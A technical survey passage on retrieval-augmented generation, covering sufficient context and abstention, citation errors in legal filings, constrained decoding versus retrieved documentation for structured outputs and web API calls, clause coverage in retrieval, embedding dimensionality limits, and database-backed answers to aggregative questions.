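A passage can be on the right topic without containing enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from the information in them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The passages do not have to be true, so a clear but outdated policy still counts as sufficient.

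The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each question's passages were sufficient to answer it. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then compared models' answers on three question-answering tests. On one of them, which requires combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

Retrieval made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this change is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. However, when the passages were insufficient, the models gave many wrong answers where they should have declined. When the passages were sufficient but the models still failed to answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer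 instead of declining.

Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient passages would also block many correct ones. The leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, mostly because they had learned the answer, or the missing part of it, in training. Whether to block unsupported answers depends on the use. A trivia app can accept them, but a bank probably shouldn't let a model answer questions about its fee policy without sufficient passages.

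Joren and colleagues tried a compromise that uses both the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model combines them into a risk score, and the system withholds answers whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. This raised the proportion of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the answers the system gave. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

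These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining. But the problem persisted in 2026, when Google's product almost never declined in Do Rosario and colleagues' test of missing answers.

### Citations and readers' trust

A correct answer can also cite a source that does not support it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors found in court filings into five types: a case that does not exist, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the claim. A database lookup works well for the first two types, but the others require a person or program to compare the sentence with the source.

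Newer models do not reliably avoid invented or mismatched citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or mismatched fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

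In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer whose brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. LLRX reports that CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, helped to produce the brief. Zhang's argument for retrieval is therefore convincing for invented decisions, but much weaker for false claims about real ones.

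Such incidents are increasing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total does not separate tools with retrieval from ordinary chatbots, and it partly reflects the growing number of people who use AI to write legal documents.

AI can help check citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 legal search tools and 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, about a quarter of which had errors. It found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0%. Together, the two figures imply that only about four in ten warnings were correct. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the original page numbering was not always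 available.

Most readers are unlikely to catch these errors. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions.

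Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that random ones reduced this gain by 0.27. Random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points. This effect is small, but a citation to an unrelated page should not raise trust at all.

When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But they checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though checking only required moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. The participants were asking questions they had chosen themselves, with little at stake, while a lawyer preparing a brief has a professional duty to be more careful. In *Farris*, the lawyer had left that checking to his staff.

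## Output formats and schemas: retrieved documentation compared with constrained decoding

Payment software that expects a number will reject a refund call containing "$35". The developer of the bank's assistant can make such errors rarer by retrieving the software's documentation and adding it to the prompt. However, Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that retrieval does not guarantee structured output. Constrained decoding can guarantee it by ruling out every token that would break the format.

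### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the assistant writes the refund call in JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs. The schema requires a numeric amount and a reason from a short list of codes. The model has just written the field name "amount" and a colon. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only four tokens can come next.

| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
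|---|---|---|---|
| `"$` | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| `thirty` | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| `35` | 0.36 | 1 | 0.90 |
| `350` | 0.04 | 1 | 0.10 |

A program called a completion engine tests whether the text could still become a valid call after each candidate token. It returns a mask, which is a list with a 1 for every token that passes and a 0 for every token that fails. The software multiplies each probability by its mask value, then divides by the total that remains so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

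p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(u) · p(u), summed over all tokens u.

The valid tokens in the example have a total probability of 0.40, so the probability of "35" becomes 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the call is complete. The model's weights don't change.

Masking makes the correct amount much more likely here, but it also raises the chance of a $350 refund from 4% to 10%, because the two valid tokens split the invalid tokens' probability in the same nine-to-one ratio they had before. The payment software would have rejected 60% of the unmasked calls before any money moved, but it accepts all the masked calls, including those with the wrong amount. The bank could prevent this particular mistake by adding a maximum amount to the schema, if its completion engine supports numeric limits.

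Testing every token in a large vocabulary is slow, so many engines do much of the work in advance. Outlines, one of three engines that Uğur and colleagues compared, turns the format into a finite-state machine (a set of states with rules for moving between them) and stores the tokens that each state allows. During generation it only has to look up the current state. JSON can nest brackets to any depth, which a finite-state machine can't track. XGrammar, another of the three, uses a machine with a stack that records which brackets are still open.

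The constraint also has to describe the particular schema, not just JSON in general. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested both kinds of constraint on 100 tasks. A general JSON grammar gave better results than no constraint, and a grammar built from each task's schema gave the best results. In the refund example, a general grammar would accept "$35" in quotation marks as the amount, because a JSON field can hold text as well as numbers.

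Because the mask works one token at a time, it can lead the model to a value to which the model assigned a very low probability. Suppose the payment software accepts only the reason codes WAIVER and FEE_DISPUTE, but the model, which lacks this list, tends to write FEE_WAIVER. The probability that it begins with FEE is 0.6, and the probability that it begins with WAIVER is 0.4. After FEE, it continues with _WAIVER 95% of the time and _DISPUTE 5% of the time. Its probabilities for the complete codes are therefore 0.57 for FEE_WAIVER, 0.40 for WAIVER and 0.03 for FEE_DISPUTE.

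The mask allows FEE because one valid code begins that way. The software picks FEE in 60% of cases, and then _DISPUTE is the only valid continuation. The system would therefore record 60% of refunds as disputed fees, even though the model gave that code a probability of only 3%. If the system instead generated complete codes and discarded the invalid ones, it would record WAIVER in 93% of the remaining cases (0.40 / 0.43).

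Retrieved documentation would help with this problem because a model with the list of codes in its prompt is less likely to start writing a code that does not exist, so the mask has less to correct.

### A test on web API calls

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieved documentation with constrained decoding on requests to web APIs, which let one program use another's services over the internet. Each request needs an endpoint, which is a web address combined with a method such as GET or POST, and usually some arguments, such as the name of a project. Most modern web APIs have a machine-readable specification that lists their endpoints and arguments. The researchers took both the retrieved documentation and the constraints from these specifications.

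The main test had 395 synthetic tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. One task was to save an Asana project as a template with a given name and make it public to its team. Another 28 tasks came from real code on GitHub and covered 11 APIs. The model had to complete JavaScript code, which a program then ran without contacting the service. The program compared the resulting request with a reference and counted it as correct only if all of it matched.

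Twenty-four open models attempted the tasks in up to four settings: with the prompt alone, with retrieval, with constrained decoding, and with both. The models date from 2023 and 2024, range from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and had no extra training in following instructions. Current models would score much higher, which would probably shrink the differences between settings.

Each passage held the full documentation of one endpoint, because an argument's description is useless without the endpoint it belongs to. The retriever supplied five passages per task, which included the right endpoint 95.2% of the time, so most of the remaining errors came from how the models used the documentation.

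For constrained decoding, a program translated each specification into patterns that narrowed the model's choices in stages. After writing a method, the model could write only an address that accepts that method. After writing the address, it could write only that endpoint's arguments, with values of the right type, and it could not close the list until it had included every required argument.

When the models had to write the whole request for a synthetic task, average correctness was 13% with the prompt alone, 22% with retrieval and 28% with constrained decoding. The averages make constrained decoding look worse than it was because they cover different models. Seven models never produced runnable code without a constraint, so the first two averages exclude them. All seven solved some tasks with constrained decoding, and its average includes their mostly modest scores.

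The first row of the table corrects for this by covering only the 16 models that produced runnable code from the prompt alone and could also use constrained decoding. A bug prevented one other model from using constrained decoding. The other rows average all the open models tested in each setting. In the "arguments only" rows, the prompt already contained the correct endpoint.

| Task | Prompt alone | Retrieval | Constrained decoding | Both |
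|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request, synthetic | 12% | 20% | 32% | 39% |
| Arguments only, synthetic | 26% | 25% | 57% | 48% |
| Whole request, real code | 40% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| Arguments only, real code | 53% | 56% | 63% | 62% |

The average gain from retrieval on whole synthetic requests is 113% in the paper's introduction and 100% in its appendix. The higher figure leaves out CodeT5+ 6B, which fell from 4% to zero. Both figures average the models' relative gains, which gives a lot of weight to models that started near zero. StarCoder 1B, for example, rose from 3% to 22%, which counts as a gain of 562%. For the 16 models in the first row, average correctness rose by roughly two thirds.

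Both methods helped less on real code. For the same 16 models, constrained decoding raised correctness on whole requests only from 53% to 55%. The larger rise in the table comes mostly from models such as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which went from 7% to 64%. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were easier because they involve common uses of popular APIs, which the models had probably seen in training. Retrieval helps little with well-known facts for the same reason.

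### Invented endpoints and unneeded arguments

With the prompt alone, the models that produced runnable code invented an endpoint in 31% of the synthetic tasks. Retrieval reduced this by 82% on average. On real code the rate without retrieval was similar, at 29%, but retrieval reduced it by only 10% according to the text and 15% according to the appendix. These estimates are very rough because there were only 28 real tasks. A rate of 29% is about eight tasks, so a 10% reduction is less than one task per model. Some models got worse with retrieval, such as DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which invented endpoints in 25% of the real tasks without it and 36% with it.

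Constrained decoding reduced invented endpoints and arguments to zero for every model on both sets of tasks, because the mask removes every token that would lead to an endpoint missing from the specification. But the mask still allows real endpoints that are wrong for the task. With constrained decoding, 81% of the whole requests for synthetic tasks ran and 28% were correct, so about 53% ran with only real endpoints and arguments but were still wrong.

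Retrieval is more useful for choosing the endpoint, because the retriever matches the task's wording to the documentation. When the prompt already contained the endpoint, retrieval lost this advantage, and average correctness on the synthetic tasks fell from 26% to 25%. Retrieval still cut the share of requests with invented arguments by 60%, but the models also added more arguments that were valid but unnecessary.

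Maninger and colleagues think the models treated the list of possible arguments as a guide to what to include. For example, Asana's optional opt_pretty argument makes responses easier to read during debugging. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in every retrieved passage, and the models used it often. The prompt had explicitly told them not to include unnecessary arguments, but this instruction only influenced the output and did not control it.

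The scoring exaggerates the harm, since a request with opt_pretty would probably still do what the user wanted. An unneeded argument could do more harm in a refund call, for example if an optional field also reversed the interest on the account. The constraint does not prevent this mistake because the schema allows the field.

Combining the two methods gave the best average for whole requests, because the retriever helped with the choice of endpoint and the mask removed invalid output. DeepSeek-Coder 33B reached 67% on the synthetic tasks this way, compared with 58% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with the prompt alone. But when the endpoint was known, adding retrieval to constrained decoding lowered the average from 57% to 48%. This suggests that a developer should retrieve documentation to choose an operation, then leave out the optional arguments when the model fills in the details. The refund assistant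 has only one operation, so it would gain little from retrieving documentation for the whole payment system.

The combination was also less predictable. Constrained decoding alone improved every model on the synthetic tasks, but with both methods Code Llama 13B fell from 18% to 7% on whole requests. On whole requests from real code, constrained decoding alone made 6 of the 23 models worse, and the combination made 9 worse. Anyone planning to use both should test the chosen model first.

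### Costs and limits of the constraints

Constrained decoding made more of the code fail to run. Among models that produced any runnable code for whole synthetic requests, the share that ran was 92% with the prompt alone, 86% with retrieval and 81% with constrained decoding. CodeT5+ 6B did worst, failing on 179 of the 395 arguments-only requests. In 43 of those failures, the model reached a point where no token was valid.

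Maninger and colleagues suggest that the mask may distort the model's probabilities, as in the reason code example. Adding documentation raised the share of runnable code by 10%, which is consistent with this. Occasional failures matter less in an editor that suggests code than in an unattended payment system, because the editor can check the syntax and try again.

Generation also slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, and to 2.3 in the worst case when the researchers added retrieval. The slowdown was mainly because their completion engine was an unoptimised prototype. In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025) constrained a model to an index of 800 million facts, and generating 4,000 tokens took 303.89 seconds instead of 300.14, an increase of about 1.2%. Speed is therefore not a good reason to avoid constrained decoding.

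Constraints are difficult to write when a specification states a limit only in prose. The Google Calendar specification states in a free-text description that a page of results can never have more than 250 entries, but its machine-readable part omits this limit, so a program that reads only that part will allow 1,000. The study's constraints checked only the type of each value, so they would have missed the limit even if the machine-readable part had included it. They also could not restrict a value that the surrounding code computed earlier and passed in as a variable. Retrieval can at least give the model the sentence about 250 entries, although the model may not follow it.

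The completion engine also needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, so the researchers could not apply their constraints to GPT-4o. A company that uses a commercial model has to rely on the provider's own schema feature, and the provider decides which kinds of schema it accepts.

### How often current models follow a schema

Leading models now usually produce valid JSON when the schema is in the prompt. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models without enforcement, and each passed its JSON check in more than 84% of cases.

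*The Structured Output Benchmark* also compared three models with and without schema enforcement on 115 audio-based tasks. Every prompt included the schema, and in the enforced runs the researchers also passed it to the provider.

| Model | JSON check passed, prompt only | JSON check passed, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
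| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The two Gemini models passed the check about 10 percentage points more often with enforcement, while GPT-5.4 passed it 6 points less often. None of the three reached 100%, so a feature that a provider calls schema enforcement does not necessarily enforce the schema. For instance, an output can hit its length limit before the final bracket, or the service can return an error. An application should still validate every output before using it.

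Complex schemas cause more serious problems. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using their providers' schema features. Excluding rate-limited calls, the services rejected 4.5% of requests with the simplest schemas and 91% of those with the most complex. Just over half of these rejections were due to limits on the schema's size or on compiling it into a form the engine can use. Many others involved schema language features that the service did not support.

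*ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 document extractions using the providers' schema features, and found that these features lowered the share of valid outputs. No model produced a valid output for a 369-field schema for companies' financial filings, with or without the feature. The features probably lowered validity because providers designed them for small, shallow schemas. A model that works from the prompt alone can skip a difficult section or leave it empty and still get the rest right. A constraint that requires every field removes this option, so a schema should usually include a value that means "not stated".

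The simplest alternative is to let the model write freely, validate the output, and ask again if it is invalid. This also enforces the schema, since the validator blocks invalid output before anything uses it. If attempts were independent, a pass rate of 87% would give a chance of 1 − 0.13³, or about 99.8%, of at least one valid output in three attempts. The actual chance is lower because a model that can't handle a schema tends to fail every time, as with the 369 fields. For simple schemas, this method is easy to build and works with any model.

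### Effects on the content of the answer

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that constrained output made weaker models more accurate but often made the first attempts of large reasoning models less accurate. In the extreme case, Hermes-4-405B's first attempts were right 92.5% of the time with ordinary JSON and 35.0% with constrained output. The difficulty of the task doesn't easily explain such a large drop, because the same model was usually right without the constraint.

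*Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives more favourable results for four small models. In one set of results, constraining both the format and the valid answers never lowered a model's average score. When Gemma2-9B had to write JSON directly, the constraints raised its score from 0% to 17.6%. The order of work mattered more for some models. Llama3-8B scored 2.4% when it wrote JSON directly under the constraints, and 31.9% when it answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the required format. If a task requires reasoning, the developer should probably let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer.

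Training a model on the task can improve both form and content. *STAGE* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on extracting data from source text. The untrained model already wrote readable JSON almost every time. Constrained decoding made more of its outputs fit the schema but did not make the values more accurate. Training without the constraint raised value accuracy by 22 percentage points and the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference by 36. Adding the constraint to the trained model lowered schema validity by four points and value accuracy by two, because the constraint sometimes blocked correct tokens.

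### Valid output that is wrong

None of the 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* got more than 80.4% of the values right, although all of them passed the JSON check more often than that. In the audio tasks, enforcement changed value accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. A constraint can ensure that a date field contains a date, but the model still has to pick the right date from the document.

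*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes common mistakes by models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models overlooked information, linked a name to an unrelated field, or got a value wrong when it required reasoning. Even rare mistakes add up across many fields. If an output has 20 independent fields and each is right 98% of the time, the whole output is right only 67% of the time.

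The same problem affects citations in systems that combine retrieval with constrained decoding. Uğur and colleagues used Turkish legal documents, each with a long identifier, and had two models cite them in a fixed format. Without worked examples in the prompt, about 3% of the references from Llama 3.3 70B were wrong, whichever of the three engines enforced the format. With one or two examples, the rate fell below 0.6%. An identifier can have the right format and still be wrong. A stricter constraint could allow only the identifiers of the retrieved documents, which would rule out invented references but still let the model cite the wrong retrieved document.

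El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) tested constraints of this kind in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. Their system retrieves a list of possible answers and lets the model write only names from that list. It stores the names in a prefix tree, where names that begin with the same tokens share a branch, so it can quickly find the valid next tokens. The list contains every answer of the relevant kind, such as all the awards in a database, so the model still has to know which ones apply.

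The researchers scored answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's names that are right) with recall (the share of the right names that the model gives). In the paper's example, a model asked to name the teams Lionel Messi has played for gives Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, Barcelona and the Spanish national team. The last should be Argentina's national team. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 75%. The constraint allows the wrong answer because Spain's national team is a real team on the list.

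On YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 32.3% without a constraint. F1 rose to 35.8% when the model could write only names from a list of 3.6 million, and to 46.0% when retrieval narrowed the list to answers of the right kind for each question. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from retrieving a good list. Precision was still only 50%, meaning half of the names were wrong although all were valid.

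Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, which required an exact match with the reference name. The unconstrained model got no credit for saying that the Washington Square Arch is made of marble, because the reference was "Tuckahoe marble". The constraint made the model use the reference names, so a lenient human marker would probably have found a smaller difference. But the constraint also corrected some real errors. When asked for the language of an Indian television series, the model incorrectly answered Punjabi without the constraint and correctly answered Hindi with it.

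El Hamdani and colleagues also put the same lists in the prompt instead of using them as constraints. They did this for smaller models and for questions whose lists were short enough to fit.

| Model | F1, neither | F1, list in the prompt | F1, list as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 8.0% | 4.3% | 14.6% |

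For the two Llama models, the list in the prompt worked almost as well as the constraint. Llama 3.1 8B found more of the right answers with the list in its prompt, but also gave more wrong ones. The smallest of the three models did worse with the list than without it, and much better with the constraint. If this pattern continues, large current models may gain little accuracy from a constraint once the valid options are in the prompt. Its main use would then be to guarantee that the output is one of the options.

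Constraints can also apply to the model's stated reasoning. In graph-constrained reasoning, the model explains its answer with a path through a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations. The mask allows only paths that exist in the graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers removed the constraint, accuracy on a set of complex questions changed little, but far fewer of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. The constraint is therefore valuable when somebody needs to check the reasoning.

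Pozzi and colleagues applied a similar constraint to single facts. The model reasons in ordinary language and writes a command when it needs a fact, and the mask then limits its output to facts in the index. On questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.0%. On another test, whose questions the model could mostly answer without the index, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 56.0%. The model was instructed to answer "I don't know" if it found no supporting fact, so it answered fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers were right (91.8% compared with 83.7%).

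The method was much less reliable on a central bank's private data about relations between companies, such as ownership and control. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 42.8%, but half of the model's answers were wrong, even though every fact it had looked up was in the bank's records. Questions with numerical answers were especially hard, and the two largest models got fewer than 10% of them right. To count the companies that a firm owns, a model has to list them all and determine when the list is complete, but the constraint ensures only that each fact on the list comes from the records.

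## Required content and complete answers: why the most similar passages are not enough

A document with mandatory clauses needs evidence for every clause, just as a count of a firm's companies needs evidence for every company. Ordinary retrieval returns the passages most similar to the query, whether or not together they cover everything the answer requires.

### Relevance and coverage

Suppose the bank plans to share customer records with a debt-advice charity, and a model drafts the agreement. The section on third parties must include three clauses: limits on sharing the data further, a retention period (how long the charity may keep the data) and a duty to report security incidents. The retriever searches the bank's policies for "transfers to third parties" and keeps the top three passages, although the policies contain five relevant ones.

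| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Clause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipients may not transfer data to third parties without a legal basis | 0.84 | Passing data on |
| 2 | How to approve a transfer to a third party | 0.81 | Passing data on |
| 3 | Which third parties may receive data | 0.78 | Passing data on |
| 4 | Recipients must delete records after 24 months | 0.55 | Retention |
| 5 | Recipients must report a security incident within 72 hours | 0.49 | Incidents |

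The retriever scores each passage separately, so the second passage keeps its high score even though the first already covers the same clause. Nothing in the ranking ensures that passages on the other two clauses are retrieved.

Kumar and colleagues measure this problem with clause-evidence coverage, the share of mandatory clauses that at least one of the top k passages supports:

CECov@k = |{q ∈ Q : some passage in Rₖ supports q}| / |Q|

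Here Q is the set of mandatory clauses and Rₖ is the set of the top k passages. The retrieval omission rate is the share of clauses left without evidence:

ROR@k = 1 − CECov@k

In the example, one of the three clauses has evidence, so coverage at k = 3 is 33% and the omission rate is 67%. The standard measures are higher. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, is 3/3, or 100%. Recall, the share of relevant passages that the retriever found, is 3/5, or 60%. If the retriever had returned passages 1, 4 and 5 instead, precision and recall would be the same, but coverage would be 100%.

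Raising k to 5 would solve the problem here, but a real collection might hold dozens of passages about third-party transfers, all ranking above the retention rule.

A clause without evidence may still appear in the draft, but the model would then be guessing at the bank's retention period.

If the developer has a list of the clauses, the simplest remedy is to search for each one separately and keep the best passage from each search. The prompt then includes a passage for every clause, although a passage may not support the clause it was retrieved for.

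### Adding the requirements to the search

Kumar and colleagues tried a different remedy in their CA-RAG system. It runs one search for each section of the document, but adds terms for the required content to the query. They used it to write data sharing agreements in health, education and finance with three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The extra terms come from an ontology and a set of policy graphs. The ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them, with 21 classes such as Data Recipient and Audit Trail. Each domain also has a policy graph, with between 79 and 267 entities, that stores obligations in a form such as "Recipient Agency REQUIRES Incident Response Procedures". For each section, a program adds to the query up to three ontology terms and three graph relations that match the heading.

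For a finance section on third-party transfers, the expanded query also mentions audit trails, incident response and retention periods. In the bank example, these terms would raise the scores of passages 4 and 5. A program can also use a policy graph to block actions, but in CA-RAG the graph affects only the search and the prompt.

To test retrieval on its own, the researchers took the top 20 passages from CA-RAG and from ordinary RAG and labelled each one as relevant or not. Pooled recall is the share of all the passages labelled relevant that appeared in the top k. At k = 6, CA-RAG raised precision from 0.527 to 0.569 and pooled recall from 0.540 to 0.595. The gain in precision is about one extra relevant passage for every four sections (6 × 0.042 ≈ 0.25). Both measures also rose at k = 3 and k = 9.

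In health, CA-RAG found evidence for more of the mandatory clauses than ordinary RAG did, especially when it retrieved more passages. In education, coverage of these clauses was already high with ordinary RAG. In finance, CA-RAG's passages directly supported fewer mandatory clauses than ordinary RAG's did, although they supported about as many of the requirements in the ontology and the graph. Extra search terms help only if they correspond to the mandatory clauses and the collection contains suitable passages.

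The researchers also compared the finished agreements. One system used ordinary retrieval and added the requirements only to the writing prompt. Clause coverage in the table is the share of a fixed checklist that the agreement covers, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The compliance score combines this share with four other automated scores. The reliability score is weighted 70% for compliance and 30% for similarity to a reference agreement.

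| Method | Clause coverage | Compliance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 75.9% | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Requirements added only for writing | 78.7% | 0.668 | 0.652 |
| CA-RAG | 77.8% | 0.673 | 0.657 |

CA-RAG also gives the model the requirements when it writes, so comparing the last two rows shows what the changed search adds. With the changed search, clause coverage was slightly lower, and compliance and reliability were slightly higher. The estimated reliability difference of 0.0099 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.0006 to 0.0203). CA-RAG's reliability was significantly higher than ordinary RAG's, by 0.0122. The differences in clause coverage are also small compared with the automated judge's average error of 2.63 percentage points against manual assessment, although some of that error should cancel out over many documents.

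A higher combined reliability score does not always mean that fewer clauses are missing. On the finance agreements, CA-RAG scored higher than ordinary RAG with all three models, but its clause coverage was higher with only one. Coverage rose from 71.1% to 78.1% with Llama 3.2 3B, stayed at 74.6% with Mistral 7B, and fell from 75.4% to 74.6% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Retrieving more passages was not a good substitute. In finance with Llama 3.1 8B, when the number of passages rose from six to nine, ordinary RAG's compliance score fell from 0.662 to 0.581, while CA-RAG's fell only from 0.674 to 0.654.

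For a developer who already has a list of requirements, putting it in the prompt is probably the better first step, since this achieved the highest clause coverage without any change to the search. But every method still left out more than a fifth of the checklist. If the wording is fixed, as with the bank's notice about fee decisions, a program can insert it so the model doesn't have to write it.

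### Which sets of passages one vector can return

A query that combines several requirements is also hard to embed, because the encoder has to represent them all in a single vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on the sets of documents that single-vector retrieval can return.

The simplest case has three documents whose vectors each contain one number, say 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them from highest to lowest, and a negative query reverses the order. The top two are therefore either 3 and 2 or 1 and 2, never 1 and 3. With two numbers per vector, the documents can sit at the corners of a triangle, and every pair then has a query that returns it. As the collection grows, two numbers eventually stop being enough too.

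The general result concerns n documents and vectors with d numbers, or dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is a query that returns exactly that set. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring document in the set always beats the best document outside it by at least 2γ. Here γ is the margin, which protects the ranking against small errors in the vectors. Then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

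where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The reason is that queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for a limited number of such queries. With 1,000 documents there are 499,500 possible pairs, so a margin of 0.1 requires at least ln 499,500 / ln 11 ≈ 5.5 dimensions, which means six.

Larger sets require many more dimensions. The bound is 425 for sets of 100 from a million documents, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web search systems usually store fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

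Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short documents about what people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are correct. The correct pairs all come from the same 46 documents and include nearly every possible pair. The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25, which matches words, was almost perfect. But its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the words in a 46-document version with synonyms, so it is not a general solution.

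Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 documents in its prompt. A strong model can therefore easily pick out the right documents once it has them, which is a reason to retrieve many candidates and rerank them.

Later work suggests that the number of dimensions is not usually the main obstacle. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the largest possible margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the vectors have. For sets of 100 documents this is about 0.05, so no embedding could achieve the margin of 0.1 on which the figure of 425 is based.

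They also proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to come close to the best margin. This number grows slowly with the size of the collection, n. For sets of k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion raises k ln(n/k) by 60%, from about 115 to 184.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested the same question on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated a good vector for each query from the known answers. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. Actual encoders, which work from the query text, rarely retrieved more than 50% and often less than 25%.

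Additional training did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of complex questions that often share few words with their answers, a trained Qwen encoder found 98% of the correct documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly but found only 7% of the correct documents for new ones. A model that stores several vectors per document found 99.8% after the same kind of training.

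Weller and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it assumes that every possible set of documents must be retrievable, which few applications need. The practical difficulty is that encoders often map a new query to the wrong part of the vector space. Searching separately for each clause of the query reduces this problem because no single vector has to represent all the clauses together.

### Counts and complete lists

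Some questions depend on so many documents that even a perfect ranking would not help. To find the youngest of 500 job applicants, a system has to check all 500 CVs, but ordinary RAG passes only the top k passages to the model. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions aggregative and proposes answering them with a database.

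In one of their examples, the question is the average number of goals per tournament across the 22 football World Cups from 1930 to 2022. The correct answer is 123.64. Ordinary RAG retrieved information about 13 tournaments, and the model calculated an average of 133.8. A second system put as many documents as possible into the prompt, which covered eight tournaments, and answered 119.25. Both systems calculated correctly from incomplete evidence, and a reader who checked the cited figures might not notice anything wrong.

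Koshorek and colleagues' system, S-RAG, prepares the collection in advance. A model reads 12 sample documents and ten sample questions and writes a schema, which for hotel pages might include the city, the guest rating and whether there is a pool. A model then reads every document and fills in one row of a table for each. When a user asks how many hotels in Paris have a pool, a model translates the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries:

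`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM hotels WHERE city = 'Paris' AND pool = TRUE`

The database checks every row, so the size of the prompt no longer limits the answer. The count is exact for the table, but the table may contain errors. In one case, the schema described a field as the company's capital expenditure without specifying units, and the model recorded 1 both for a company that spent one million and for a company that spent one billion.

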